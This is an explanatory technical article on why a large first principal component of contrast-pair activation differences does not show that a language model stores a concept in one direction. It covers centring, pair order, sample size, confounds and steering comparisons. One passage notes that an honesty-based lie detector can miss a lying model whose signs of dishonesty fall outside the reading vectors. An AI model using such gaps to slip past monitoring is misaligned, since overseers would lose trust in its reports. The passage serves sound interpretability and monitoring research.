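# How variance explained in contrast-pair differences can overstate how simple a representation is

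## What are contrast pairs, and why is a large first component read as simplicity?

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position it holds a vector called the activation, often made up of several thousand numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside such models, often by looking for concepts in activations, such as whether a review is favourable, whether a statement is true, or whether a request is harmful. One popular technique is to take pairs of texts that differ in the concept, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and find the direction along which most of the differences lie. Even if that direction accounts for, say, 80% of the variance, that isn't enough to conclude that the model stores the concept along a single direction.

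### From two sentences to a percentage

A contrast pair is two texts meant to differ only in the concept under study. For example, "The soup was delicious" and "The soup was disgusting" are meant to differ only in whether the writer liked the soup. Researchers run both sentences through a model, record the activation at the last word of each, and subtract the second from the first to get a difference vector. Whatever the sentences share, such as the soup, the past tense and the length, should mostly cancel, leaving their differences. But "delicious" and "disgusting" also differ in spelling, in how common they are and in the words that usually surround them, so a single difference vector mixes the concept with these incidental differences. Researchers therefore collect many pairs, about films and hotels as well as soup, and hope that the incidental differences vary from pair to pair while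 the concept stays the same.

There are two common ways to boil the resulting pile of vectors down to one direction. The simpler is the difference of means, which for paired data is just the average difference vector. The alternative is principal component analysis (PCA) or its close relative singular value decomposition (SVD). Both search for the directions along which a set of vectors is largest or varies most, and the winner is the first component. If $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are the difference vectors and $v$ is the first component, scaled to length one, then the variance share is

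$$\frac{\sum_i (d_i \cdot v)^2}{\sum_i \lVert d_i \rVert^2},$$

the fraction of the total squared length that lies along $v$. (Many analysts subtract the average difference vector first, which can change the figure a lot.)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and three contrast pairs gave the differences (4, 1), (5, −1) and (3, 0), which average to (4, 0). The squared lengths are 17, 26 and 9, for a total of 52. A direction almost exactly along the first axis accounts for 50 of the 52, a variance share of 96%. Drawn as arrows, the three differences point nearly the same way, so most people would probably call the concept one-dimensional.

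### How the practice arose

The habit comes from word embeddings, which predate today's language models and give every word one fixed vector. In these embeddings, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, suggest that this regularity helped make linear representations prominent.

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) wanted to remove gender stereotypes from a 300-dimensional embedding trained on Google News, so they first had to find how the embedding represented gender. They took ten word pairs, including she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John. To check the pairs, they asked crowd workers to list words that are gendered by definition, and 75% to 93% of those words, depending on the pair, lay closer to the correct member. They knew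 the differences between paired words would not be parallel, because words have other uses. "Man", for example, is also a verb and an exclamation. They scaled each of the ten difference vectors to length one and ran PCA, and a single component explained most of the variance.

They printed a second chart beside that one for comparison, averaged over 1,000 draws of ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions. In this second chart, the variance falls gradually from one component to the next. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each of the ten components gets roughly a tenth of the variance. The comparison shows that ten random vectors would not have produced the first chart, but this is a weak test because random vectors have nothing in common. Ten differences that shared anything substantial would have a larger first component, whatever they shared and however many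 further dimensions gender took up. Bolukbasi and colleagues were careful to present it as a hypothesis that the first component "captures the gender subspace". They allowed that the subspace could have more dimensions and wrote their algorithms to work with any number.

Six years later, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) applied the method to language models and a harder concept, truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* tests whether a model's activations reveal which statements are true even when its output is false. They gave each yes–no question both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two is true, and the method does not need a label showing which. The most conspicuous difference between the two sides is the final word, so they averaged all the "Yes" activations and subtracted that average from each one, then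 did the same for the "No" activations. The remaining difference within each pair should point from false to true for some questions and from true to false for others. If truth is the main thing left, these differences spread in both directions along one line. PCA finds that line, and the side of zero on which a question falls gives the answer.

The paper's own method, contrast-consistent search, instead trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. Training rewards the probe for giving the two answers probabilities that sum to one, and for being confident. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe reached 71.2% accuracy and the first component reached 70.1%. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a classifier trained on the correct labels gave 83.7%.

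A gap of about one point between the elaborate method and plain PCA suggests that the contrast pairs were doing most of the work. A line of algebra makes this less surprising. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the scores of the two sides along some direction, each with an average of zero after the subtraction. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY].$$

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which is a kind of confidence. The last term adds to the total when the scores have opposite signs, which is a kind of consistency. PCA on the differences already favoured roughly the same properties as the special training. If so, the choice of pairs in such a study deserves more scrutiny than the algorithm applied to them.

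Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) generalized the recipe in *Representation Engineering*. They typically used between 5 and 128 pairs, scaled each difference to length one, ran PCA, and called the first component a "reading vector". A new activation's score for the concept is its dot product with this vector. They did this for honesty, morality, power, probability and emotion, among others, and used the vectors both to score activations and to change what models do.

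The difference of means became the main method for steering (changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations). In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs, whereas an earlier method used only one, and shifted all seven behaviours they tested on multiple-choice questions. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a study of a neural network for particle physics, describes the difference of means as the most common way to build a steering vector in language models. PCA on pair differences is still used. The steering toolkit *EasySteer* (2025) includes it, with an added step to set the direction's sign, which PCA leaves arbitrary.

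The idea that models represent features as directions became known as the linear representation hypothesis and gained many followers. Lee and colleagues found 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

### Three claims under one word

The inference at issue runs like this. Across many pairs that differ in a concept, the first component explains most of the variance; therefore the concept is one-dimensional in the model. Its pull comes from the fact that the reverse holds under ideal conditions. If a concept shifted every activation by the same vector, and the pairs differed in nothing else, then all the difference vectors would be identical and the variance share, computed without subtracting the average, would be 100%. A high share therefore looks like confirmation. But other arrangements produce high shares too, and "one-dimensional" can mean at least three things:

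- **Geometry:** the difference vectors lie near a line.
- **Reading:** one direction holds all the information about the concept that a probe could read.
- **Behaviour:** one direction carries all of the concept's effect on what the model does.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) made a similar theoretical distinction in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They separated three notions of "linear": the pair differences share a subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. In their workshop slides, they said it was unclear how these notions relate. They later showed that the three can be unified under a suitable definition of angle and length, though Lee and colleagues point out that the proof covers only the final layer. Even then, these notions are weaker than the claims about reading and behaviour above, because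 information about the concept may remain after removing a direction along which a probe works.

A linear representation can also have more than one dimension. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give the example of the days of the week. Some models arrange them in a circle, which requires two dimensions.

A variance share directly measures only the geometry of the sampled pairs, and a probe may be able to read a distinction from directions that hold very little of the variance. Suppose the favourable sentence in every pair lies 10 units further along axis A. Along axis B, it lies 1 unit higher if the subject is a restaurant and 1 unit lower if it is a film. With equal numbers of each, axis A is the first component and holds 100 of every 101 units of squared length, a share of 99%. If axis A is deleted, a probe trained only on restaurants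 can still separate good restaurant reviews from bad ones perfectly, provided that activations vary little along axis B for other reasons. What a probe can read depends on the size of a gap relative to the scatter around it, so even a small gap is readable when there is very little scatter.

The first component of ten gender-pair differences measured gender well in a word embedding, but removing it left much of the gender information in place. Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed this component, which they treated as the gender direction, and Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined the resulting embedding in *Lipstick on a Pig*. They sorted the 1,000 words that had been most biased into two clusters, which still matched the words' former gender leaning 92.5% of the time. A classifier trained on some of the biased words predicted the leaning of others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before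 the removal.

That result is limited because the classifier could draw curved boundaries, and a linear probe might have done worse. *Null It Out* (2020) removed gender from another embedding by finding and deleting one direction at a time for 35 rounds. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reported that deleting just the direction of the difference between the class means protected about as well against linear probes, and that random deletions after it performed much like the extra rounds. So despite the 35 rounds, one well-chosen direction may hold nearly everything a linear probe can use. The first component of a handful of pairs may or may not be that direction.

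The variance share is an even weaker guide to behaviour, because behaviour depends on what later layers do with a direction. Burns and colleagues recognised this problem. If one stretches a direction in activation space and shrinks the weights that read from it by the same factor, the variance along that direction changes but the network's behaviour does not. Yao and colleagues add that which changes leave behaviour the same depends on where in the model one reads the activation, so the problem is worse in some places.

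Experiments also show that the direction of greatest variance can miss the behaviour. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared steering vectors on a small Llama chat model. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it, the difference of means brought 90% of test answers into line with the target, compared with 68% for the first component of the differences. When they plotted the activations, the two classes differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the PCA vector. This may be partly because the variant of PCA they describe measures variation around the average difference and so ignores the shift that all pairs share. The two methods can also agree closely. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a cosine similarity of about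 0.95 between a PCA direction for sentiment and the difference of means in the first layer of GPT-2 small, where 1 would be a perfect match.

### What depends on the answer

The claim about reading is the one that matters for monitoring. Zou and colleagues built a lie detector that scores a model's activations along reading vectors for honesty. If some signs of dishonesty fall outside those vectors, the score can stay low while the model lies, and a high variance share on the training pairs would not reveal the problem. They acknowledged that their reading method establishes only a correlation. To show that an activity pattern is necessary, they wrote, researchers have to remove it and measure how much performance drops, and to show that it is sufficient, researchers have to remove the concept completely, put the pattern back and see whether performance recovers.

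Anyone who edits a model relies on the claims about both reading and behaviour. Gonen and Goldberg worried that software that ranks job applicants could still learn to favour men after the gender direction was deleted, because stereotyped words continue to cluster. Steering requires less, since a vector can be useful without producing the whole effect, but the geometry still matters. Across 36 datasets, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that how well positive and negative activations separate predicts how reliably a steering vector works. This separation is different from the variance share, because difference vectors can lie close to a line while the two classes overlap heavily, if the activations vary far more between topics than between the two sides of a pair.

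## What does the percentage of variance explained measure?

In the earlier example, three contrast pairs gave the difference vectors (4, 1), (5, −1) and (3, 0), and one direction accounted for 96% of their squared length. With the same model and pairs, subtracting the average difference, (4, 0), from each vector leaves (0, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0). The first component now accounts for 75% of the squared length, and it runs along a diagonal, 45 degrees away from the average difference.

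Analysts call the calculation centred if they subtract the average first and uncentred if they don't. Textbook PCA is centred, but researchers in a number of fields apply SVD to the raw data and often call the result PCA too, as *On Relationships Between Uncentred and Column-Centred Principal Component Analysis* (2009) notes. The choice can depend simply on which function someone calls. In the statistics language R, "princomp" centres the data and "svd" doesn't, as Honeine (2014) points out in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*. So "the first component explains 80% of the variance" could refer to either calculation, and the two can give different directions as well as different percentages.

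### The average and the scatter around it

Write each difference vector as $d_i = m + e_i$, where $m$ is the average difference and $e_i$ is that pair's deviation from it. Uncentred components come from the second moment, the matrix that gives the average squared length of the differences along any direction. It splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i d_i^\top = m m^\top + C, \qquad C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i e_i^\top.$$

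The cross terms vanish because the deviations add up to zero. $C$ is the covariance matrix, and centred PCA uses only this matrix. The average squared length of the differences likewise equals $\lVert m \rVert^2$ plus the total variance $\operatorname{tr} C$, which is the average squared length of the deviations.

The direction of $m$ already holds at least $\lVert m \rVert^2$ of that total, and the first component can only do better, so

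$$\text{uncentred share} \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert m \rVert^2}{\lVert m \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr} C}.$$

If the average difference is twice as long as a typical deviation, the uncentred share is at least 80%. This minimum holds whether the deviations lie along one line or spread over a thousand dimensions. A high uncentred share therefore mostly means that the average is large compared with the scatter. In that case the first component also points almost the same way as the average, so it is unsurprising that uncentred PCA and the difference of means agree.

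The mean has no effect on the centred share, which depends only on the shape of the scatter. For example, suppose every difference vector is $3a + b$ or $3a - b$, equally often, where $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and have length one. Each difference has squared length 10. The average is $3a$, so the second moment is $9aa^\top + bb^\top$, and the first component is $a$, which explains 90%. After centring, only $+b$ and $-b$ remain, so the first component is $b$, which explains 100%. The differences need both directions, but someone who saw either figure alone would probably conclude that the concept has one dimension. The restaurant and film reviews in the previous section had this form, with a shift of 10 in place of 3, so centring would have turned 99% for axis A into 100% for axis B.

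Honeine showed that centring always lowers the total variance by the squared length of the mean, and that the variance along the first centred component is at most that along the first uncentred component and at least that along the second. In the example, the uncentred variances are 9 and 1, and the centred one is 1. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) describes the case where the mean lies along the first uncentred component. Centring then removes that component and moves the others up one place without changing their variances. The paper reports that its data come close to this case.

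A direction's share can therefore rise from 10% to 100% without any increase in the variance along it, because the total has shrunk from 10 to 1. A centred share is hard to interpret unless the analyst also reports how much of the original squared length remained after centring.

### The order within pairs

An uncentred analysis gives the same components if someone swaps the two texts in any of the pairs. Swapping turns $d_i$ into $-d_i$, and the minus signs cancel in $d_i d_i^\top$. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, states this as a lemma. He takes the first component of uncentred differences between true and false sentences, and because of the lemma he needs to know only which sentences form a pair, plus one overall sign, to know which end of the line means "true". (Pairs also count in proportion to their squared length.)

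This is convenient, but it also means that an uncentred share doesn't measure whether the concept pushes activations in a consistent direction. If the true sentence lies one unit further along $a$ in half of the pairs and one unit less far in the other half, the share is 100% even though the average difference is zero. Using $a$ to guess which sentence in a pair is true would then be no more accurate than chance.

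The order within each pair matters to a centred analysis, because swapping changes the average. Swapping a random half of the pairs that gave $3a \pm b$ makes the differences $3a$ or $-3a$, plus or minus $b$, with an average close to zero. Centring then removes almost nothing, and the first component is $a$, with about 90% of the variance, whereas in the original order it was $b$, with 100%. Some steering software avoids the problem by giving PCA every difference together with its reverse, which makes the average exactly zero.

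Which version is right depends on the purpose. Burns and colleagues needed to remove the average because it mostly came from the words "Yes" and "No". In the example's terms, $a$ was the word and $b$ was truth. If a researcher instead puts the favourable review first in every pair, favourableness is part of the average, so centring removes it.

One software library shows what can then go wrong. The programmer vgel, in *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, introduced repeng, a Python package that makes steering vectors by running PCA on pair differences and keeping one component. A user of the package, bamdad, in *Two bugs in repeng*, reported what happens when the positive text is the same in every pair, such as "Tell me about oceans", and only the negative text varies. Let $p$ be the activation for the fixed text and $q_i$ the activation for the varying one, with average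 $\bar q$. Then

$$d_i = p - q_i, \qquad m = p - \bar q, \qquad d_i - m = -(q_i - \bar q).$$

The package centres the differences, so the fixed text cancels out and the result depends only on how the negative texts differ from one another, not on oceans. The measurements agree with this. At every layer, the package's vector had a cosine of 1.000, ignoring sign, with the first component of the negatives alone. To check stability, bamdad also computed the vector from separate halves of the data. The cosine between the two halves' vectors was about 0.1 to 0.4 for PCA and about 0.98 for the difference of means.

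The report explicitly covers only pairs with a fixed positive text. In vgel's own examples, both texts vary from pair to pair. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other an untruthful person, and both continue with the same fragment of a factual sentence. Here too the swap from "untruthful" to "honest" is the same in every pair, so centring should remove much of it, yet the vectors worked. Adding the honesty vector made the model write an apology to its boss for being late, and subtracting it made the model write that the sky had been green. One likely reason is that the strength of the concept varied between pairs. If the differences are $2a$, $3a$ and $4a$, their deviations from the mean are $-a$, zero and $a$, and centred PCA still finds $a$. The fragments ranged from a single word to most of a sentence, so the instruction probably didn't affect them all equally.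 But this depends on luck, since something unrelated to the concept could easily vary more than its strength does.

The second bug made the results vary between runs. For activations with more than 500 dimensions, the package used a randomized version of SVD without fixing the random seed, so the same data gave a different vector each time. The difference was too small to notice for strong concepts, but for weak or abstract ones, the cosine similarity between vectors from different runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. When the second component explains nearly as much variance as the first, a small numerical difference can rotate the first component substantially.

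### What an average hides

The difference of means avoids the centring problem, but it can't show how many dimensions a concept has, because the difference between two averages is always one vector. Suppose a concept has ten perpendicular directions, and each pair differs by one unit along one of them, with all ten equally common. The average difference points equally along all ten. Its cosine with any individual difference is only 0.32, and the uncentred share is 10%.

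Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, prove an exact version of this point for conceptors. A conceptor is a filter, fitted to a collection of activations, that keeps some directions of activation space more strongly than others. If researchers fit it only to the averages of two classes, measured from their midpoint, it keeps exactly one direction, the difference of means, because both averages lie on one line through the midpoint. If they fit it to all the individual activations, it keeps a single direction only if all the variation within each class is along that same line.

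Real activations also vary in other ways. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested filters on held-out texts with five language models. Keeping twenty directions instead of one increased the share of squared length that survived the filter by 7.2 percentage points for sentiment, 15.1 for political stance and 13.2 for depression. The one direction in a difference of means therefore comes from the averaging, whatever the individual activations look like. The result doesn't show that these concepts have twenty dimensions, since the extra directions may reflect topic or wording, as the researchers caution.

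Averaging also makes a weak pattern look strong. Suppose one direction holds 20% of the squared length of every difference vector, always with the same sign, and the other 80% is independent noise spread over a very large number of dimensions. A single difference then has a cosine of about 0.45 with the shared direction. In an average over $n$ pairs, the shared part stays the same while the noise mostly cancels, and its squared length falls from 0.8 to about $0.8/n$. The cosine between the average and the shared direction is therefore

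$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8/n}}.$$

With 5 pairs this is about 0.75, and with 33 pairs it is about 0.94. At 33 pairs the average is an excellent estimate of the shared direction, but four-fifths of each difference still lies in other directions.

The same goes for tests of stability. If someone splits 400 such pairs into two halves and compares the average differences, the expected cosine is about 0.98, even though the individual differences are 80% noise. That is as good as the agreement bamdad found for the difference of means. Such agreement shows that there are enough pairs to estimate the average well. The uncentred variance share is more informative here. With 33 pairs it would be about 22%, which fairly describes how little the differences have in common.

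### When the average steers better

Though it reveals nothing about dimension, the average is a good choice for steering. Im and Li prove that it is the best single vector in one specific sense. Suppose one wants to add the same vector $v$ to every negative activation so that each lands as close as possible to its positive partner. The average squared error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert d_i - v \rVert^2 = \lVert m - v \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr} C,$$

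which is smallest when $v = m$. The remaining error is the whole of the scatter. In the 20% example, the best possible vector would leave about 80% of the squared distance in place, so "best" can still be fairly poor. Im and Li also point out that if every difference is the same vector, the difference of means recovers it exactly, whereas centred PCA has no first component to return because there is no variance left. The case that most deserves the name "one direction" is the one where centred PCA fails completely.

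Their theorem is about distances between activations, so it doesn't guarantee anything about behaviour, but their experimental results are mostly consistent with it. They compared the methods at the same layer and tuned the strength of each vector on separate questions. On multiple-choice tests, the difference of means beat the first principal component of the differences (the PCA vector) for all seven behaviours, by between 6 percentage points for wealth seeking and survival instinct and 48 for self-awareness. For refusal, 64% of answers matched the target whether they added or subtracted the PCA vector, so it seems to have had very little effect.

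This might be partly because the PCA vector was short. Im and Li scaled the first component to length one and multiplied it by at most 3, while the difference of means kept its natural length. If the average difference was much longer than 3 units, the two vectors differed substantially in length as well as direction, and the experiment doesn't separate those effects. Their corrigibility plot, described earlier, suggests that direction was a problem for at least that behaviour.

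The difference of means was less dominant when the model wrote free-form answers. GPT-4 rated how well each answer fit the target behaviour, and Im and Li compared the ratings after adding a vector with those after subtracting it. The difference of means again did better than PCA for every behaviour, but a vector from a trained classifier did better than both for corrigibility, survival instinct and wealth seeking.

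Adding the difference of means can also make the target answer less likely. This happened for all seven behaviours on multiple-choice questions where the model already favoured that answer. The answer's probability fell by 44 percentage points for corrigibility and 53 for survival instinct, whereas the PCA vector lowered it by about 1 point for corrigibility and raised it by 6 for survival instinct. A possible reason is that $m$ was derived as the right distance to move from the negative side to the positive side, so adding it to an activation already on the positive side may push that activation outside the usual range. The overall advantage of the difference of means came from questions where the model did not already favour the target answer.

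A newer comparison is less favourable to the average. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues asked a GPT-6 judge whether steered text expressed a sentiment, a political leaning or a state of mind more strongly than unsteered text. Adding the difference of means won 13.4% of comparisons, with ties counted as failures. A conceptor with a single direction won 50.1%, and that direction need not line up with the difference of means. However, a conceptor rescales what is already present in an activation instead of adding a fixed vector, so the result says as much about the operation as about the direction. (Simply prompting the model won 74.4%.)

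On this evidence, the difference of means is a better choice than PCA when the pairs have a consistent order, the concept shifts most of them in a similar way, and the activations to be steered start on the negative side. When the order is unknown, as it was for Burns and colleagues, the average difference contains little of the concept, so PCA is the natural choice.

### How well the pairs match

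The scatter also depends on how the researcher matched the texts. If $U$ and $V$ are the activations on the two sides of a pair, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(U - V) = \operatorname{Cov}(U) + \operatorname{Cov}(V) - \operatorname{Cov}(U, V) - \operatorname{Cov}(V, U).$$

The last two terms measure how much the two sides vary together. If both texts in a pair are about the same hotel, the hotel's contribution appears on both sides and cancels in the difference. If the texts are unrelated, nothing cancels, and the difference contains the variation from both sides.

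Suppose again that matched pairs differ by $3a \pm b$, and that each text's topic adds variation with an average squared length of 5, spread thinly over many other directions. With matched topics, the topic cancels and the uncentred share is 90%. If we shuffle the negative texts so that each positive text has a random partner, the topics no longer cancel and contribute 5 from each side. The average squared length rises from 10 to 20, and the share falls to 45%. The activations haven't changed, and neither has the difference of means, which doesn't depend on the pairing. Half of the original 90% share therefore came from matching the topics.

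Good matching is useful because it removes variation unrelated to the concept. But it makes the percentage of variance explained hard to compare across studies, and that percentage is a poor guide to how the activations themselves vary. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, give the identity above and note that one class alone doesn't determine the covariance of the differences. They also tested three language models on seven traits, including sycophancy and humour. In all 21 combinations, conceptors fitted to paired differences spread over more directions than those fitted to activations that showed the trait. So subtracting pairs doesn't reliably make the geometry simpler, even though it removes what the texts have in common. They note that the differences can have a strong average direction and still have broad structure around it.

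### Counting dimensions with few pairs

Some researchers report a number of dimensions, such as the stable rank, instead of a percentage. The stable rank is the total squared length divided by the squared length along the first component. For uncentred data, this is one over the variance share, so a share of 80% gives a stable rank of 1.25. Like the percentage, the stable rank doesn't depend on how the rest of the variance is distributed.

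The participation ratio uses all of the components. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances along them (or, for uncentred data, the average squared lengths), then

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Five equal components give a participation ratio of 5. Adding a tiny sixth component barely changes it, whereas the ordinary rank of the matrix would rise to 6. For the $3a \pm b$ example, the uncentred participation ratio is $100/82$, or about 1.2, and the centred one is exactly 1. Both are again close to 1, but the main direction is $a$ before centring and $b$ after it.

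The two measures can differ a lot when there is a long tail of small components. Suppose the first component holds 20% of the squared length and another 400 components share the remaining 80% equally. The stable rank is 5, the participation ratio is about 24, and it takes 351 components to reach 90% of the total. All three numbers are correct, and a paper could report any of them as the dimension. But when the first component is large, the participation ratio adds little information to the stable rank, because it always lies between the stable rank and its square. If the first component holds 80% of the squared length, the participation ratio must be between 1.25 and about 1.56, however many directions the other 20% occupies.

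Small samples push these estimates down. After centring, $n$ difference vectors can span at most $n - 1$ dimensions, so no analysis of 33 pairs can find more than 32, even if the model uses thousands. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximation for the participation ratio:

$$\frac{1}{\text{estimate}} \approx \frac{1}{\text{number of inputs}} + \frac{1}{\text{number of neurons}} + \frac{1}{\text{true value}}.$$

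The formula assumes centred data with vectors of similar length, and that all three quantities on the right are large. The term for neurons matters mainly for brain recordings, where experimenters can observe only some of the cells. With a language model, a researcher can record every number in the activation, so the number of pairs usually limits the estimate. If the scatter is spread equally across 400 dimensions, 33 pairs give an estimate of about 30, and even 1,000 pairs give only about 286.

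The bias arises because the usual formula multiplies pairs of inputs together, including each input paired with itself. An input always matches itself perfectly, so these pairs make the data look more repetitive than they are. Chun and colleagues correct for this by averaging only over pairs of distinct inputs. One version of their estimator corrects only for the sampling of inputs, which suits a fully recorded model. In their tests on brain recordings and language model activations, the corrected estimate didn't depend on the sample size. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased.

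The variance share has the opposite bias and is too high in small samples. Suppose the differences are pure noise, with similar lengths and random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions. Each of the $n$ components then gets roughly $1/n$ of the squared length, and the first gets slightly more, as with the ten random vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues used for comparison. Zou and colleagues typically used 5 to 128 pairs. The first component would hold about 1% with 128 pairs, but about 20% with 5 pairs, or 25% after centring. Noise that favours a few directions gives a higher figure, so a proper null baseline needs more care than this calculation.

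Noise adds to the share of variance explained by real structure. In the example where one direction truly holds 20% of each difference, the expected uncentred share is about $0.2 + 0.8/n$, or 22% for 33 pairs and 36% for 5. In the extreme case, a centred analysis of two pairs, the first component explains 100% of the variance for any concept in any model, because subtracting the average of two different vectors always leaves two exactly opposite ones.

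## Can something other than the concept supply the variance?

A difference vector contains everything that differs between two activations. Suppose a researcher studying politeness takes polite texts from business letters and rude ones from online chats. The difference vectors will reflect politeness, but also topic, length and layout, any of which could easily have a larger effect than politeness.

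Such a confound can raise the variance share in two ways. It becomes part of the average difference $m$ if it differs in the same way in every pair, and part of the covariance $C$, the scatter around that average, if it differs one way in some pairs and the opposite way in others. Many confounds do both. For example, business letters are longer than chats on average, but by an amount that varies from pair to pair.

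### Confounds in the average

Suppose the average difference is the sum of three perpendicular parts, with length 1 for the concept, 2 for topic and 2 for format, and the remaining scatter has a total variance of 1. Then

$$\lVert m \rVert^2 = 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, \qquad \text{uncentred share} \ge \frac{9}{9 + 1} = 90\%, \qquad \cos(m, \text{concept}) = \frac{1}{3}.$$

With so little scatter, the first component lies within about 3 degrees of $m$, so its cosine with the concept is also about one third. The differences lie close to a line, but the concept supplies only a ninth of the squared length of their average. Steering along $m$ moves an activation two units along topic and two along format for every unit along the concept.

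More pairs of the same kind wouldn't help, and two halves of the data would give almost exactly the same wrong direction. Centring doesn't help either, because it removes the concept's shift along with the topic and the format.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a confound of this kind in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark whose concepts include fishing terms and references to islands, and sorted the example texts into five topic clusters. One training set kept the natural mix of topics, and another of the same size took about 90% of its examples from a single cluster. The steering vector was the average activation for the target concept minus the mean of all the concepts' average activations.

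With the skewed set, this vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. That direction therefore accounted for 72% of the vector's squared length, leaving at most 28% for the concept and everything else combined. A language model scored the steered text from 0 to 2, combining the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score was 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed one. When the researchers used their knowledge of the topics to delete the topic direction from the skewed vector, the score returned to 0.583, so nearly all of the drop seems to have come from that direction.

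Their correction, Contrastive Covariance Steering, doesn't need to know the topics. (It shares the initials CCS with contrast-consistent search, the method of Burns and colleagues, but the two are unrelated.) It measures how far each concept's texts scatter around a centre common to all the concepts. For a concept $c$ with covariance $\Sigma_c$, whose average lies at $\delta_c$ from that centre, the scatter is

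$$S_c = \Sigma_c + \delta_c \delta_c^\top.$$

This has the same form as the uncentred second moment in the previous section, so it contains both a concept's variation and its displacement. The method then subtracts the average scatter of the other concepts from that of the target $t$:

$$A_t = S_t - r \cdot \operatorname{average}_{c \neq t}(S_c),$$

where $r$ sets the strength of the penalty. The leading eigenvectors of $A_t$ are directions in which the target's texts lie far from the centre and the other concepts' texts mostly don't. The method keeps the part of $\delta_t$ that lies in the space of these eigenvectors and uses it as the steering vector. In the planted-topic experiment, the corrected vector had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic direction and scored 0.543, which is 88% of its own score on the natural mix.

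The correction needs labelled examples of other concepts that also vary along the confound. If a topic appeared only in the target's texts, there would be nothing to subtract along the topic's direction, and the topic would remain in the estimate of the concept. If the other concepts overlapped with the target, the correction could remove some of the target too. Xenos and colleagues found that five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit, and that scores peaked at twenty and fell at fifty. Each concept also needs enough texts for a decent estimate of its scatter.

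Filtering helped even without a planted confound. On the full AxBench test, it raised the score of the ordinary difference of means by 0.28 to 0.36 points in three models. This suggests that the average computed from ordinary steering data already contains a good deal of unrelated material, though the filter might also help for other reasons.

### What careful pairing can cancel

The planted topic got into the vector because the target and comparison texts were about different things. One could reply that closely matched pairs would have prevented this, because whatever the two texts in a pair share should cancel.

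*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) is a good example of careful pairing. For each concept, the researchers had a language model produce 100 subjects and put each one into a fixed template, giving pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". The two sentences differ only in the last word, so it is hard to see how their topic or layout could differ.

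Still, one can say exactly what such a pair leaves in place. Let $x$ be everything the two texts share, and let $h(x, +)$ and $h(x, -)$ be the activations on the two sides. Define $A(x)$ as half their sum and $B(x)$ as half their difference. Then for any model whatsoever,

$$h(x, \pm) = A(x) \pm B(x), \qquad d = 2B(x) = 2\bar{B} + 2\,\bigl(B(x) - \bar{B}\bigr),$$

where $\bar{B}$ is the average of $B(x)$ over the pairs. Pairing removes $A(x)$ completely, however complicated it is. It leaves the average effect of the edit, $2\bar{B}$, and the way that effect changes with the shared content.

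The average effect includes everything that comes with the edit. Like "delicious" and "disgusting" in the soup example, "happy" and "sad" differ in more than their meaning, and with a fixed template the other differences, such as length, are identical in all 100 pairs. When the edit inserts "not", negation can have a larger effect than the concept. The same can happen when the edit changes an answer label. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that the label dominates both difference-of-means and PCA vectors in that case. A researcher can weaken such confounds by using many different words for each side, such as "cheerful" and "gloomy" or "delighted" and "miserable". The difference in length then varies from pair to pair and partly cancels in the average, but it adds to the scatter around the average, where PCA can still pick it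 up.

### Confounds in the scatter

In a variant of the example with a concept of length 1 and a topic of length 2, the format now matches. The topic part points one way in half of the pairs and the opposite way in the other half, and the remaining variance of 1 is spread thinly over many other directions. The topic cancels in the average, so the difference of means points exactly along the concept. But the topic still supplies 4 of the 6 units of average squared length, so it is the first uncentred component, with a share of 67%. Centring raises that share to 80%.

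This suggests comparing the first component with the average difference, which is easy to do. If they point in clearly different directions, something other than a consistent shift supplies much of the variance. Agreement is less informative, because a confound in the average affects both in the same way.

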